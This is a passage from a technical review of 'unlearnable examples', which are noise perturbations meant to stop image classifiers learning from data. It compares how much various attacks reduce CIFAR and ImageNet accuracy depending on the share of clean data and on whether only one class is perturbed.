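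Adding AR images lowered the accuracy of Sandoval-Segura et al.'s network by 3.2 points when 40% of the data was clean and by 4.9 points when 10% was. With 5% clean data, accuracy fell from 74.97% to 62.69%, plus or minus 5.58 over four runs. (The text of the paper puts this drop at about 9 points, but the table gives 12.3.) Sandoval-Segura et al. call AR data "worse than useless", and in their experiments the same is true of most other noise. With 5% clean data, error-minimizing noise lowered accuracy to 67.82% and sixteen-block noise lowered it to 67.24%. With 40% clean data, all six kinds of noise lowered accuracy by between 1.9 and 4.4 points.

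The simple version of the shortcut account doesn't predict this, since images that the network labels by their noise shouldn't affect what else it learns. One possible cause is batch normalization, a standard part of a ResNet-18, which rescales features using averages collected during training. If 95% of the training images carry noise, those averages may be a poor fit for clean test images. Recomputing them on clean images only, without changing any weights, would show how much of the accuracy loss they cause.

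*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a much larger drop than any of the attacks above caused with this much clean data. Training on the clean half of the data gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the perturbed images lowered it to 69.68%. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, so an attack that raises it has to make the classes overlap. The perturbed images may then contradict the clean ones, which an easy extra pattern does not do. If so, something other than a shortcut causes part of the drop.

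*When Priors Backfire* also reports little effect on networks that start from pretrained weights. Adding perturbed images to clean ones usually raises accuracy slightly, but BAIT, the paper's own attack, slightly lowers accuracy when 10 to 30% of the data is perturbed.

### Perturbing a single class

How the clean images are distributed matters more than how many there are. If an attacker perturbs 5,000 CIFAR-10 images chosen at random, the network still scores about 92% or 93%. If the 5,000 images are all the airplanes, it can no longer recognize airplanes. Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, where one class has only 500 training images:

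| Noise on one class | CIFAR-10, that class | CIFAR-10, the others | CIFAR-100, that class | CIFAR-100, the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 94.3% | 88% | 76.6% |
| Mutual-information attack | 0.0% | 95.1% | 1% | 77.1% |
| Error-maximizing | 0.2% | 95.3% | 3% | 76.2% |
| Error-minimizing | 2.2% | 95.4% | 8% | 76.7% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 0.5% | 95.6% | 12% | 76.8% |
| Neural tangent | 4.0% | 95.1% | 26% | 77.0% |
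| Game-theoretic | 0.3% | 95.1% | 86% | 77.4% |
| Autoregressive | 0.7% | 94.9% | 90% | 77.1% |

The shortcut account explains the CIFAR-10 columns well. Every training image labelled "airplane" carries noise and no other image does, so the network can treat noise as the sign of an airplane. The training set contains no clean airplanes to correct this. A clean airplane in the test set lacks the noise, so the network gives it one of the other nine labels. Accuracy on airplanes therefore falls to nearly zero, below the 10% expected from guessing. The other classes have no shortcut, so the network has to learn them from their content.

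The account also predicts that the network will mistake clean airplanes for other things but almost never mistake other things for airplanes, since neither carries the noise. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports this asymmetry for its attack, FUSE. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the birds, their network was confident and accurate on the other classes but uncertain and nearly always wrong about birds.

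When Yu and colleagues added LSP noise to five of the ten classes, the network's accuracy was 2.9% on those five and 93.2% on the rest. The damage was less confined on a hundred classes of ImageNet, where the mutual-information attack lowered accuracy on the poisoned class from 92% to 16% but also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 80.31% to 72.61%. The shortcut account does not explain the drop in the other classes.

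The shortcut explanation makes a prediction that would be easy to test. Fresh random noise on each image is almost harmless when every class has it. If only the airplane images had it, a model could identify them by the presence of noise alone, so the noise should become a working attack.

### Why AR noise fails on one class in a hundred

On CIFAR-100, a network trained with AR noise on one class still gets 90 of that class's 100 test images right, compared with 88 without the noise. The noise predicts the label as perfectly as it does on CIFAR-10, and adding AR noise to all hundred classes lowers the same network's accuracy to 6.19%. If a network always relied on an easy pattern that predicts the label, it should have failed on this one class too.

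Zhu, Miao and colleagues suggest that an attack on 1% of the data has too little influence on training. A batch of 128 images contains about one perturbed image, compared with about thirteen in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the training signal for learning the noise is much weaker. The network also learns edges, textures and shapes from the other 99 classes, and these help it classify the perturbed class. AR noise is especially vulnerable to this because networks learn it late even when every image contains it. By the time the network could have learned the filters, it may already be classifying the perturbed images by their content, which leaves little loss to reduce.

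Some attacks still work when only a small share of the data is perturbed. Yu and colleagues put LSP noise on the photos of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people, less than half a percent. The network recognized those 50 people 13.6% of the time and everyone else more than 80%. Networks learn LSP noise within the first epoch, so the contrast with AR noise suggests that learning speed matters more as the perturbed share shrinks.

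The game-theoretic noise fits this less well. It also fails on one class of CIFAR-100, leaving 86% accuracy, although a linear model can fit 99.63% of CIFAR-10 images that carry it. It may be weak on CIFAR-100 in general, since a ResNet-18 still reaches 22.79% accuracy when the noise covers every class, the highest of the nine attacks in the study. AR noise could be tested further by perturbing ten classes of CIFAR-100 instead of one, each with its own rule. Every class would still have 500 images, but the perturbed share would rise to 10%, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If the model failed on those classes, the small share of perturbed data would be the cause of AR noise's failure on a single class. If the model still classified them well, the small number of images per class would be the more likely cause.
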